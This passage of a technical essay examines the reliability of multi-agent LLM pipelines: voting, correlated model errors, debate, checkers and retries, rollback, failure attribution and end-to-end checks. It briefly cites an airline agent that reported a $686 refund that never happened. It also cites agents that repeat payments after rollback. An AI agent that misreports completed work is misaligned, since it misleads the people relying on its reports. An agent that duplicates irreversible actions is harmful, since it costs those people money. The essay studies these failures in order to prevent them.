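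The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But on 1,255 inputs, at least two programs failed. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) gives 127 as the number expected if the programs had failed independently.

Some pairs of programs had failures that overlapped almost completely. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and a California program failed on all of them. If the two programs had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been less than one.

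Knight and Leveson attributed the shared faults they described to the difficulty of the problem, not to the specification. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0° or 180°, and more than one programmer checked for only one of the two. Four other programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding.

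Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the study. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it. Knight and Leveson had concluded only that several versions together may be less reliable than they would be if they failed independently, and had left open whether several versions are still more reliable than one.

### The same experiment with coding agents

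In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents instead of students. They combined five coding tools, 23 models (including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6) and three programming languages to produce 69 programs. Of these, 48 passed the 200 tests.

On 429 of the million inputs, at least two programs failed together, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many programs made the same geometrical mistake. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several of the coding tools.

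Changing the tool made only a modest difference. Among pairs of programs that both failed at least once, 65% of pairs from the same tool failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 55% of pairs from different tools.

Ron and colleagues still found that voting helped. Across every possible group of three programs, the average number of failures was 131, down from 387 for a single program. They call this strong evidence for the method, but the average is misleading because one very bad program caused more than half of all the failures, and any two sound programs could outvote it. Voting removed the unusual mistakes but had almost no effect on the common one. Groups that failed at all did so on about 416 inputs on average, nearly the same as the 419 on which programs in each language failed together.

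A developer can detect this much overlap with a million tests, but not the tiny overlap that matters in an aircraft or a reactor. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence when the required failure rate is extremely low.

### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) presents MAKER, a system from Cognizant AI Lab that used voting in a chain of agents to solve the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution with 20 disks has 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves, and a single wrong move counts as failure.

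Earlier tests had found that leading models working alone could usually manage five or six disks, which take 31 or 63 moves, and then failed almost every time. MAKER used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model without special training in reasoning, and made no errors in over a million moves. It combined three techniques:

1. Each agent makes one move. It sees the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returns its move and the new position. It never sees the rest of the history, so the growing record of earlier moves can't distract it.
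2. Several agents attempt each move, and the system keeps asking for more attempts until one answer is ahead of every other by *k* votes.
3. The system discards any reply that breaks the required format or runs beyond 750 tokens, and asks again.

Developers often repair a badly formatted reply to avoid paying for another, but Meyerson and colleagues found that bad formatting and long replies were signs of confused reasoning. The error rate was about 0.1% for replies of ordinary length and around 10% for those over 700 tokens.

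Long or badly formatted replies were rare, so discarding them barely changed the average error rate. It helped more by making errors less correlated. When the system kept long replies and repaired bad formatting, the first two votes were both wrong on far more moves than the one or two expected by chance.

### How large a lead is enough?

Suppose each vote is right with probability *p*, and every wrong vote is for the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins. It contains *w* wrong votes and *w* + *k* right ones, so its probability is

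*p*ʷ⁺ᵏ(1 − *p*)ʷ

Now swap every right vote for a wrong one and every wrong vote for a right one. The wrong answer wins this mirror-image sequence, which has probability *p*ʷ(1 − *p*)ʷ⁺ᵏ. Dividing the first by the second gives (*p*/(1 − *p*))ᵏ, whatever *w* is. Every winning sequence has such a mirror image, so these are also the overall odds that the right answer wins. As a probability,

success at one step = 1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ)

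For a task with *s* steps, we raise this to the power *s*. The table shows the result for the 20-disk puzzle with an agent that is right 99% of the time.

| Lead required (*k*) | Chance of a wrong move at one step | Success over the whole puzzle | Average votes per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | Practically zero | 1 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | Practically zero | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 34% | 3.1 |
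| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% | 4.1 |

Raising the lead *k* from 3 to 4 votes makes such a difference because each additional vote divides the error rate by about 99, and at *k* = 3 the expected number of wrong moves is still close to one. GPT-4.1 mini was more accurate than the example assumes, so *k* = 3 was enough in the real run. At 99.9% accuracy, the formula gives a 99.9% chance of success with *k* = 3.

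The rule also suits short chains. With *p* = 0.95 and a lead of two, the ten-stage pipeline would succeed 97% of the time, compared with 93% for a vote among three. Each stage would need only 2.2 attempts on average, because the first two usually agree. These figures again assume independent errors.

### Why does the cost grow so slowly?

Each vote increases the right answer's lead by one with probability *p* and otherwise reduces it by one. The lead grows by an average of 2*p* − 1 per vote, so reaching a lead of *k* takes about *k*/(2*p* − 1) votes. A task with *s* steps therefore takes roughly *s* × *k*/(2*p* − 1) model calls.

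A longer task needs a larger *k*, because the chance of error at each step has to fall as the number of steps, *s*, rises. But at 99% accuracy, one extra vote of lead allows for a task 99 times as long. So *k* grows with the logarithm of *s*, and the total cost grows as *s* ln *s*, only a little faster than the number of steps. The agents attempting a move can work at the same time, so the waiting time grows roughly in proportion to *s*.

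This applies only if each agent takes one small step. If an agent makes 500 moves before the vote, at 99% accuracy per move, its whole sequence is right only 0.7% of the time. Few attempts would match exactly, so the system would have to run many before one answer led the vote. By the paper's formula, solving the puzzle this way would cost more than 100 times as much as voting on every move.

### What the puzzle supplied

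Each agent's prompt included the strategy, so no agent had to work out how to solve the puzzle. The steps were tiny and nearly uniform, and a short description of the disks was all the next agent needed. An ordinary program could count the votes by checking which answers matched exactly. The researchers also knew the right move for every position, so they could measure the model's accuracy on a sample and choose *k* before paying for the full run.

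Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a simple program can solve the Towers of Hanoi without a language model. They used the puzzle to test the ability to carry out a plan separately from the ability to devise one. MAKER shows that voting can stop errors from compounding over a very long chain, but it does not show that most long jobs can be divided into a million steps like the puzzle's.

In the report pipeline, converting figures to common units is a similar task, but interpreting them is not. One analyst might write that costs fell because of lower volumes, and another that weaker demand cut costs. A model would have to decide whether these count as the same answer, and it could be wrong. Meyerson and colleagues suggest using a model in this way, and report promising early results on multiplying large numbers with agents that also vote on how to divide up the task.

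The formula also uses the same *p* for every step. Suppose the model chose the right move only 40% of the time at one position in the puzzle. With *k* = 3, the right move would win that vote 23% of the time, so this one step would usually ruin the million-step run. In the real run, one step needed 18 rounds of voting before an answer led by three votes.

### Can one model outvote its own mistakes?

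Repeated attempts help only if the model's mistakes vary from one attempt to the next. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, asked GPT-4o nine multiple-choice questions 1,200 times each, leaving out the passages the questions were about. On three of the questions, it chose the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time, so more votes would only have made that answer look more certain.

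Average accuracy doesn't show how much voting will help. Voting raises a stage's accuracy from 95% to 99.3% if the stage has a 5% chance of error on every filing, but leaves it at 95% if the stage always fails on the same 5% of filings. METR's repeated runs of GPT-5 showed that real agents are somewhere in between.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that models often choose the same wrong answer, so using several models may not remove an error. They compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions from Stanford's Helm leaderboard and 349 models on another set of them from Hugging Face. For each pair of models, they looked only at questions that both got wrong.

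| Leaderboard | Same wrong answer, average pair | Expected if both guessed among the wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Helm | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed more often, by about 7 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2 on Helm, after allowing for accuracy and other features. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. The best models, which developers usually want to combine, are therefore the ones whose mistakes overlap most.

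A few of these agreements count as errors only because the test is flawed. Bradley tested 37 models on more than 12,000 questions and found seven where at least 36 models chose the same answer and it was marked wrong. In six of the seven, the official answer was wrong or more than one option was correct. Such cases were rare, so they can't explain the general pattern.

Agreement on a wrong answer also makes the failure harder to notice. If two of three extractors are wrong but report different figures, there is no majority, and the system can stop or ask for help. But if both report $71.2 billion, that figure wins the vote. Similarly, a checker catches fewer errors when it shares the worker's blind spots.

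Using different models can still help despite these results. Even on Helm, when two models were both wrong, they gave different answers 40% of the time, and in Singh and Pawar's tests DeepSeek caught some of the planted figures that Gemini had missed.

### Is debate better than a vote?

Agents that disagree could also debate the question. In a typical debate, each agent answers alone, reads the others' answers and revises its own, often for several rounds. A final vote decides the result. Debate is meant to let a good argument persuade agents that were wrong, which a vote alone can't do.

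In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) separated the two effects by also counting votes before any discussion. They tested five copies of a small model on seven sets of questions covering subjects such as arithmetic, medicine and common sense.

| Method | Average accuracy, Qwen2.5-7B | Average accuracy, Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Five agents vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
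| All-to-all debate, two rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| All-to-all debate, five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Debate through a central agent, two rounds | 65.5% | 60.9% |

Voting did best on average, even though two rounds of debate require three times as many answers as voting. With Qwen, the whole difference came from arithmetic, where voting scored 99% and all-to-all debate scored 76%. On the other six sets, both averaged about 73%, and debate did slightly better on some, including medicine and common sense.

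Choi and colleagues explain the lack of improvement with a model that works like drawing balls from an urn. Suppose an agent's belief is an urn with six balls for the right answer and four for the wrong one, so it answers correctly 60% of the time. It hears five answers from agents that are also right 60% of the time, and adds a matching ball for each answer. On average it adds three right balls and two wrong ones, so the urn then holds nine right balls out of 15, which is still 60%.

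Any one debate may move towards the truth or away from it, but each agent's expected accuracy stays the same from round to round, which makes the process a martingale. The proof assumes that agents count answers and ignore the quality of the arguments, so it leaves out the main reason for holding a debate. But in the experiments the agents' average accuracy also stayed roughly flat, which suggests that good arguments were rarely decisive.

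Debate did much better in an unrealistic version where Choi and colleagues used the answer key to stop agents from changing a correct answer. With Qwen, average accuracy after five rounds rose to 82.9%. Some of the correct answers were presumably lucky guesses that the rule preserved. Still, the gain suggests that a reliable way to recognise correct answers would help more than further discussion.

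Newer studies mostly agree that debate adds little to voting:

- *Beyond Symmetric Agents* compared the two at the same number of answers, across 23 small models. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026), three agents debating for three rounds did no better than nine independent votes on three of four tasks, and did 2.3 percentage points worse on the fourth. The debates also used 3.4 times as many tokens, because the agents had to read one another's answers.
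- *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) tested copies of the same model on difficult general-knowledge questions. Agents that revised their answers alone did at least as well as agents that debated, for all three models.
- *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) found that debate beat voting only slightly on average, because many of the questions it gained were offset by others it lost.

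*HCP-MAD* (2026) provides some evidence that debate can do better than a simple majority vote. Different models debated and then took a weighted vote, scoring 54.0% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, compared with 52.5% for a simple majority. If the test was the common 198-question version, which fits the percentages, the difference is three questions.

The usefulness of a debate may depend on mixing different models. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, mixed teams overturned 63.7% of the wrong majorities from the first round, while teams of identical models overturned 42.9%. When most agents in an identical team are wrong, they probably all share a weakness, so none of them is likely to supply the argument that would correct the answer. Discussion also makes the agents' answers less independent, to a degree that depends partly on how the team is structured.

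### Which stages are worth repeating?

Voting among parallel agents helps only if the right answer is the most common one on almost every input, not just on average. The agents also have to make their mistakes for different reasons, and something more reliable than the agents has to compare their answers. In the report pipeline, extracting figures, converting units, calculating changes and adding citations come closest to meeting these conditions.

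A developer can test for shared mistakes before paying for extra copies. Suppose two extractors are tested on 1,000 figures whose correct values are known, and each gets 50 wrong. If their errors are independent, both should be wrong on two or three of the same figures. If one fifth of the failures are common-cause, both should be wrong on about 12. If both are wrong on close to 50, the second extractor adds almost nothing.

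When the overlap is large, changing what the agents read may help more than changing the model. One extractor could use the annual filing and another the company's results announcement, so a bad scan would affect only one of them. Yu and colleagues' experiments support this, since an error in a shared source did far more damage than one that reached a single agent. Both documents might still contain the same mistake if the company made it.

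If the pipeline uses a three-way vote at those four stages, and one fifth of failures there are common-cause, task success rises from 60% to 69%. Even if voting made the four stages perfect, success could not exceed 74%, because each of the other six would still be right only 95% of the time. Most of those six produce plans or prose, which are hard to vote on because two good answers rarely match.

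## How much do checks between stages help?

A checker (a program, test, model or person) accepts or rejects a stage's output before the next stage uses it. If the output is rejected, the stage tries again. Unlike voting, a check needs only one answer, so it can also cover plans and prose that are hard to vote on.

### What a check does to the error rate

A checker has a catch rate *c*, the share of wrong outputs it rejects, and a false-alarm rate *f*, the share of correct outputs it rejects.

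Suppose the extracting agent has an error rate of 5%, and its checker has a catch rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. Of 10,000 outputs, 500 are wrong and 9,500 are right. The checker lets through 100 of the wrong ones and 9,025 of the right ones, so about 1.1% of the accepted outputs are wrong. In general,

share of accepted outputs that are wrong = *e*(1 − *c*) / [*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)(1 − *f*)]

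If a retry is as likely to be right as a first attempt, the same share applies to every round of retries. With such a check after each stage, the ten-stage pipeline succeeds about 90% of the time instead of 60%. Each stage needs about 1.1 attempts on average, in addition to the checks.

When errors are rare, the catch rate matters much more than the false-alarm rate. Raising the catch rate to 95% would increase the pipeline's success rate to 97%, while eliminating false alarms would barely change it, since they mainly cause extra attempts.

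A checker improves accuracy only if it rejects wrong outputs more often than right ones. If *c* and *f* are equal, the formula gives the original error rate. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) describes a judge with this problem. When asked whether agents had succeeded at customer-service tasks, a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model called 99% of the runs failures. About 90% of the runs had failed, so its verdicts would have looked about 90% accurate. But even the probabilities behind those verdicts separated successful runs from failed ones no better than chance.

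### When a retry repeats the mistake

The 90% figure depends on each retry being a fresh attempt. Suppose instead that half of the extractor's errors come from bad scans that it misreads every time, and that the checker has a 20% chance of missing each wrong answer, independently of earlier checks. If the extractor keeps retrying a bad scan, a wrong answer eventually passes the check. The stage's final error rate is then about 3%, and if every stage has this problem, the pipeline succeeds only 73% of the time.

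Limiting retries prevents some of this damage. A wrong figure from a bad scan has a 20% chance of being accepted after one attempt, 49% after three and 89% after ten. After two or three rejections, using another source or asking a person makes more sense than running the same agent again.

A checker might catch 80% of errors in general but only 40% of those made by an agent that shares its blind spots. Pipeline success would then be 72%, so a developer needs to measure the catch rate on errors from the agent being checked.

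### The ceiling on retries

Letting a cheap model try until an answer passes a checker may not make it as good as an expensive one. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) showed that accuracy can't rise above the share of accepted answers that are right, because more attempts don't make the checker any better.

For example, an agent that is right half the time would reach 83% accuracy with the same 80% checker and unlimited retries. An agent that is right 90% of the time would do better in one unchecked attempt.

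Stroebl and his co-authors tested this on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. They sampled at least 200 programs per task from each model, checked them with the benchmark's original tests, and then ran a much larger set of tests to find wrong programs that had passed. In one task, the program had to keep only the positive numbers in a list. One solution turned decimals into whole numbers, but it passed because the original tests contained no decimals. Weaker models produced more of these false passes, and some could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries.

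Answers accepted on later attempts are also more likely to be wrong. Suppose 90 of 100 tasks are easy, with a 2% error rate, and ten are hard, with an 80% error rate. With the same checker, about 2% of the answers accepted on the first attempt are wrong. That share rises to 14% on the second attempt and 37% on the third, because most of the easy tasks have already passed the check.

Stroebl and colleagues saw this pattern. When a wrong program did four times as much harm as a right one did good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in that comparison, even if computing was free. When wrong programs did enough harm, it was best not to use the model at all. False passes increased much more steeply for some models than for others, and the researchers could not explain why.

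In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) measure the ceiling as "verifier gain", the share of accepted answers that are right minus the agent's accuracy without a checker. In the extractor example, this is 98.9% − 95% = 3.9 percentage points. They had 12 models check one another's answers, with up to ten attempts at each problem. The more attempts they allowed, the more closely the actual improvement followed the predicted gain. A developer can therefore estimate the ceiling from one round of checks on answers whose correctness is known, before running any retries.

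### Rules, programs and tests

Format rules take little compute and rarely reject good work, but they catch only errors of form. For example, a rule that requires a cost to be a positive number in dollars would accept $71.2 billion even if that figure were wrong.

A program that checks content can do more. For example, it can test whether revenue minus costs equals gross profit if the extractor's notes include all three. This test would catch the Boeing error unless another figure were wrong by a matching amount. The program misses cases nobody thought to test, like the missing decimals in HumanEval. A developer can add a test for each such case after finding it.

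### A second model as checker

Models can check work that simple programs can't, but their error rates vary widely. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of measured error rates, cites a language model that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones on MATH-500, a set of maths problems. A specialised scoring model, AceMath-7B-RM, accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones.

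The table applies these rates to the ten-stage pipeline, assuming fresh retries.

| Checker | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Pipeline success | Attempts per stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 60% | 1 |
| Example above | 80% | 5% | 90% | 1.1 |
| Language model | 66% | 16% | 81% | 1.2 |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 98% | 39% | 98% | 1.7 |

The strict checker does best, even though it rejects two-fifths of the correct work, because a retry does little harm compared with an error. Its advantage in practice is probably smaller, because the wrong answers in its test were artificially corrupted, which may have made them easy to spot. Retries also won't help if a checker rejects a correct answer every time because of how it is written, and *Checking the Checkers* notes that specialised checkers tend to miss valid variants.

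Errors are harder to catch without the source. When Gemini and DeepSeek checked without the filings, each missed about a quarter of the figures that Singh and Pawar planted.

Lu and colleagues compared 37 models on nine sets of problems. Checkers from a different model family gave the largest gains, and models that checked their own answers gave the smallest. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong answers that came from themselves or their own family. Checks helped most in maths and logic, so these results may overstate the benefit of checking a stage that interprets figures.

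The choice of second model also matters. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), the best and worst set-ups with a different model as reviewer were 8.3 percentage points apart. By a rough keyword count, 187 of the 1,995 false alarms came from gaps in the reviewer's knowledge, and most of those were claims that a feature or tool did not exist. The reviewer's severity ratings were a weak guide to which complaints were real, since it rated 70% of its correct findings major or critical, but also 55% of its false alarms.

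### Can a model review its own work?

A model often overlooks a mistake in its own answer that it would correct in someone else's. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) calls this a blind spot and puts it at 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The models were able to correct the kind of error they overlooked. On one set of maths problems, they used far more words that signal a correction when the error came from outside, and inserting "But" or "However" after their own errors led them to fix some.

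Models that reason before answering may benefit less from a separate review. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of Qwen3's answers but only 1% to 2% of those from the older Qwen2.5 and Llama 3. They suggest that Qwen3 does much of the checking before it answers.

Self-review is more useful when the model has new information. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports in its literature summary that self-correction is unreliable without feedback from outside the model. Telling the extractor to "check your work" is therefore a weak check. Showing it that its figures don't add up, or having it reread the filing, gives it information it can use to correct errors.

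### What people add

The evidence on how well people catch errors is less direct. People found most of the silent failures in Wu's collection, but those incidents were selected, so we can't use them to estimate what share of such failures people catch.

Finding the cause of a failure is slow. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), three experts went through 184 logs of failed runs, which took about 84 hours, or 27 minutes per log. They were unsure of 15% to 30% of their answers. Deciding whether to accept a single figure should be much quicker, especially with the filing open at the right page. Even so, people can check only a small share of what agents produce, and their time is best spent on outputs that automatic checkers disagree about or that would do serious harm if wrong.

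### How often should a chain save its work?

A check is more useful if the chain can return to a point before the error. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the work, and going back to one is called rollback. If the chain saves its work after each successful check, only the stages since the last checkpoint have to be rerun after a rejection.

Frequent checks cost more in themselves but leave less work to redo. Suppose a perfect check costs half as much as a stage, and the pipeline repeats every stage since the last checkpoint when the check fails. For blocks of *m* stages and a check that costs *k* stages, the expected work per block is

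(*m* + *k*) / (1 − *e*)ᵐ

| Stages between checks | Expected work for the report, in stages |
|---|---|
| 1 | 15.8 |
| 2 | 13.9 |
| 5 | 14.2 |
| 10 | 17.5 |

The best interval between checks is roughly √(*k*/*e*), or about three stages here. If a check took only a twentieth as much work as a stage, as a simple program might, checking after every stage would be best.

Even when checks are imperfect, the main benefit of checking between stages may be that it saves work. If a single check of the finished report also caught 80% of bad reports and rejected 5% of good ones, the pipeline would succeed 88% of the time, close to the 90% with ten separate checks. But it would run about 15 stages per accepted report instead of 11.

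### What does rollback have to restore?

Deleting the last few messages from an agent's conversation doesn't undo what the agent did. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes work in which rewinding the conversation failed to restore files, but system checkpoints succeeded. A full rollback also has to remove anything the agent wrote to its long-term memory during the abandoned attempt. Otherwise, the extractor could reload the wrong cost figure after the pipeline had deleted it everywhere else.

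After a rollback, the agent should usually keep some record of why the attempt failed. In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026), the agent can call a rollback tool but must give a concrete reason, and it returns to the earlier state with a lesson about what went wrong. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context and working environment together, and also carries over information from previous attempts. Keeping a short lesson seems safer than keeping the whole failed attempt, since small models given their old programs often wrote nearly the same ones again.

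### Why check before an irreversible action?

Returning to a checkpoint cannot undo a payment or unsend an email, and it can lead the agent to repeat the action. *ACRFence* (2026) gives the example of an agent that transfers money, returns to a checkpoint from before the transfer, and tries again. The agent writes a new reference number, so the bank treats the second request as a new payment.

To prevent this, the system needs a record of every action it has released, kept outside the part that it rolls back. It can then reuse the earlier result instead of repeating the action. Some systems also record a compensating action for each step, such as cancelling a booking. As *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* points out, this works only if such an action exists and succeeds.

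These protections are uncommon in research on agents with lasting memory. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works, found some form of rollback in only 27. Methods for undoing effects on the outside world were even rarer.

A check just before the action avoids the problem. The agent can place a payment or email in a holding area for a checker to examine before release. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites evidence that this reduced irreversible mistakes. In the report pipeline, the strictest check belongs just before the system sends the report to a client or trades on its figures, because an error missed there may be permanent, while a false alarm causes a delay.

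### Finding the stage where a failure began

When a report turns out to be wrong, the developer needs to know which stage to fix. Zhang and colleagues created the Who&When benchmark to test whether models can identify that stage. It contains the 184 logs that the experts examined, with 126 short logs averaging about nine steps and 58 long ones averaging about 50. The model must name the decisive error and the agent that made it. The decisive error is the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success.

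Zhang and colleagues first tried GPT-4o. It named the agent most accurately (53.5%) when it read the whole log at once, and the step most accurately (14.2%) when it went through the log one step at a time. Both figures average the results for short and long logs. Random guessing would have found the right step about 12% of the time.

Accuracy has improved a great deal since then. The table shows how often each method named the exact step.

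| Method | Short logs | Long logs | All logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 19% | 4% | 14% |
| GPT-4o, one step at a time (Zhang and colleagues) | 20% | 8% | 16% |
| GPT-4o, tracing how errors spread (Liao and colleagues) | 50% | 33% | 45% |
| Best result from a simple prompt (Zheng and colleagues) | 52% | 39% | – |
| GLM-5.2, tracing dependencies (Deng and colleagues) | – | – | 53% |

*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) used the same model as the first experiments, so its gain came from the method. The method works backwards from the wrong result, follows the information each step used, and picks up to four steps that may have caused the failure. The model then judges whether correcting each one would have prevented the failure.

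Better models help too. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) simply asked leading models to name the step that caused the failure. GPT-5.6 Terra did best on short logs, and Claude Opus 4.8 did best on long ones, at 39%. Judging by the percentages, they scored only about half of the logs, so the 39% is probably 11 out of 28. In *CoEvo-RSI*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that open-weight models given a simple prompt still did badly on the long logs, at 3% to 12%.

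*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) achieved the best result on the full benchmark and also named the right agent 72.3% of the time. In one log, an agent had to count the films that appeared in two top-ten lists. A web-browsing agent retrieved the right table at step 12, a second agent overlooked *Demon Slayer* at step 16, and the wrong count appeared at step 19. Because DeFA records which steps use which earlier results, it could compare the table with the second agent's reading of it and correctly trace the error to step 16.

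Such analysis can use many tokens on long logs. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) reduces this by starting from the final result and following the handoffs back, so the model reads only the related steps in detail. In the main tests, it was 1.8 to 3.3 percentage points more accurate than the best rival and used 66% to 90% fewer tokens.

### How far to trust these scores

Planted errors are much easier to find than natural ones. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) identified the exact step where the error occurred in 91% of logs with planted errors, but only 27% of logs from a benchmark of natural failures. Finding a disabled agent, as REPA did, is similarly easy.

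A method can also score well without reading the log, so developers should always compare it with a rule that blames the last step every time. In Naagarajan and Streif's customer-service data, that rule was right 67% to 96% of the time. Most of those failures were omissions, in which the agent gave up, and the labels put the error at the point where it did so. Replaying the runs confirmed a decisive step in only 66 of 596 failures, and on those the rule did little better than chance.

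Some failures have no obvious single origin. For *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), the benchmark behind the 27% result, three experienced developers labelled failures independently. Their agreement on the step where a failure began was 0.64, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. In *ReCast* (2026), three leading models agreed unanimously on the step in 766 of 1,496 failures, and 384 cases had to go to human reviewers.

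An imperfect method for diagnosing failures can still be useful when applied to many of them. Zhang and colleagues found that even their early methods correctly identified which agent in one system caused the most failures, although they were often wrong about individual logs. Deng and colleagues gave DeFA's diagnoses to a system that writes instructions for agents, and accuracy on later tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than with that system's usual method. In the report pipeline, a developer could run such a method on a few dozen bad reports to decide which stage's output to correct by hand first.

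## Why check the finished result as well?

A report can pass every check between stages and still be wrong. Suppose a checker approves the extractor's figures, and a program then copies them into the analyst's spreadsheet with this year's and last year's costs swapped. The analyst's checker compares the calculations with the spreadsheet and approves them too. The report now shows a rise in costs instead of a fall, although no agent made a mistake.

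To catch this error, someone has to compare the finished report with the company's filings. An end-to-end check does so by testing the finished result against the original goal.

### Copying a file safely

The classic argument for end-to-end checks comes from computer networks. *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) describes a program that copies a file from one computer to another. A disk can misread the data, software can copy it incorrectly, memory can fail briefly, the network can lose or alter part of the file, and either computer can crash.

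Designers could try to make every step reliable. Saltzer and his co-authors proposed a check at the end instead:

1. The first computer stores a checksum with the file. This is a number calculated from the contents, and it almost always changes if the contents do.
2. The second computer receives the file and writes it to disk, then reads it back and recalculates the checksum.
3. The first computer compares the two checksums. If they differ, the program sends the file again.

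A perfectly reliable network would remove only one of the dangers, so the program would still need the final check. With that check in place, a more reliable network only reduces the number of retries.

A network at MIT used a checksum on each hop between gateways, the computers that pass data from one local network to another, but had no check on the finished result. Programmers knew about the checksums and assumed the network was reliable, even though nothing protected the data while it was inside a gateway. One faulty gateway swapped a pair of bytes about once per million bytes. The programmers repeatedly sent an operating system's source files through it, and some of the files became corrupted. Their owners had to find the damage by comparing the files with old printed listings.

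If the swaps were random, a file of 100,000 bytes had about a 10% chance of being damaged on each pass, and a 63% chance over ten passes.

Saltzer and colleagues claim that some functions, such as reliable delivery, can be provided "completely and correctly" only with the help of the programs at the two ends. They also justify checks along the way as a way to improve performance, and they call their argument a guideline, not "an absolute rule".

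### Where does an agent's task end?

The argument depends on choosing the right endpoints. The ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet, confirmed that each message had arrived, but this rarely helped the programs using it because it didn't show whether the receiving computer had *acted* on the message.

The airline agent that reported a refund of $686 shows the same problem. A checker that read only the agent's message would have approved it, because the evidence that no refund existed was in the airline's database.

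In the report pipeline, the final checker needs the client's original request and the company's filings, not just the analyst's notes.

### Which premises hold for agents?

The argument works well for files because the original still exists, so the final check is almost perfect. Resending the file does no harm and usually works because failures are rare.

Agents' tasks often lack these advantages. A new report, for example, has no original to compare it with. DELEGATE-52 avoided this problem by having models reverse their own edits, but few tasks can be reversed. Without checks, about 40% of the ten-stage pipeline's reports are wrong. Trying again may repeat the mistake, or an action such as a payment.

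A final check is still needed because only a comparison with the original goal can show that the goal has been met. If that check is nearly perfect, earlier checks affect only performance, but when it misses some errors, they also make the accepted results more accurate.

### The cost of starting again

Saltzer and colleagues recognised that a final check alone becomes impractical for long files. In a network that loses one message in 100, a file of 1,000 messages arrives complete about once in 23,000 attempts. If the network resends each lost message, the transfer takes only about 1,010 messages in total.

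The same thing happens in a chain of agents. The table extends the earlier ten-stage comparison to longer chains. As before, every check is perfect and takes half as much work as a stage, and the table gives the amount of work in stages.

| Stages in the chain | One final check, full reruns | A check after every stage |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17.5 | 15.8 |
| 20 | 57 | 32 |
| 50 | 656 | 79 |
| 100 | about 17,000 | 158 |

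The two designs take about the same amount of work at ten stages, but at 100 stages the design with only a final check takes more than 100 times as much, because error-free runs are so rare.

Now suppose the checks have the 80% catch rate and 5% false-alarm rate used earlier. Suppose also that in 5% of runs of the ten-stage pipeline, something damages the data between stages, where no stage's checker can detect it.

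| Checks | Reports that are correct | Work if a check costs half a stage | Work if a check costs a twentieth of a stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 10 | 10 |
| After every stage | 85% | 16.4 | 11.5 |
| Final check only | 86% | 16.8 | 16.0 |
| Both | 96% | 20.2 | 13.8 |

Using both kinds of check produces far more correct reports than using either alone. If the checks take little work, using both also takes less work overall than relying on the final check alone, because fewer finished reports have to be redone. These figures apply only if the damage is intermittent, as it was in the MIT gateway. If the copying program swapped the columns every time, rerunning the pipeline would not help.

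Saltzer and colleagues suggest starting with whatever reliability is easy to provide inside the system, then seeing whether the final check fails too often. For the report pipeline, that would mean using simple programs to check formats and sums, counting how many finished reports the final check rejects, and adding more resource-intensive checks between stages only if that number is too high.

### Proofs that a program can check

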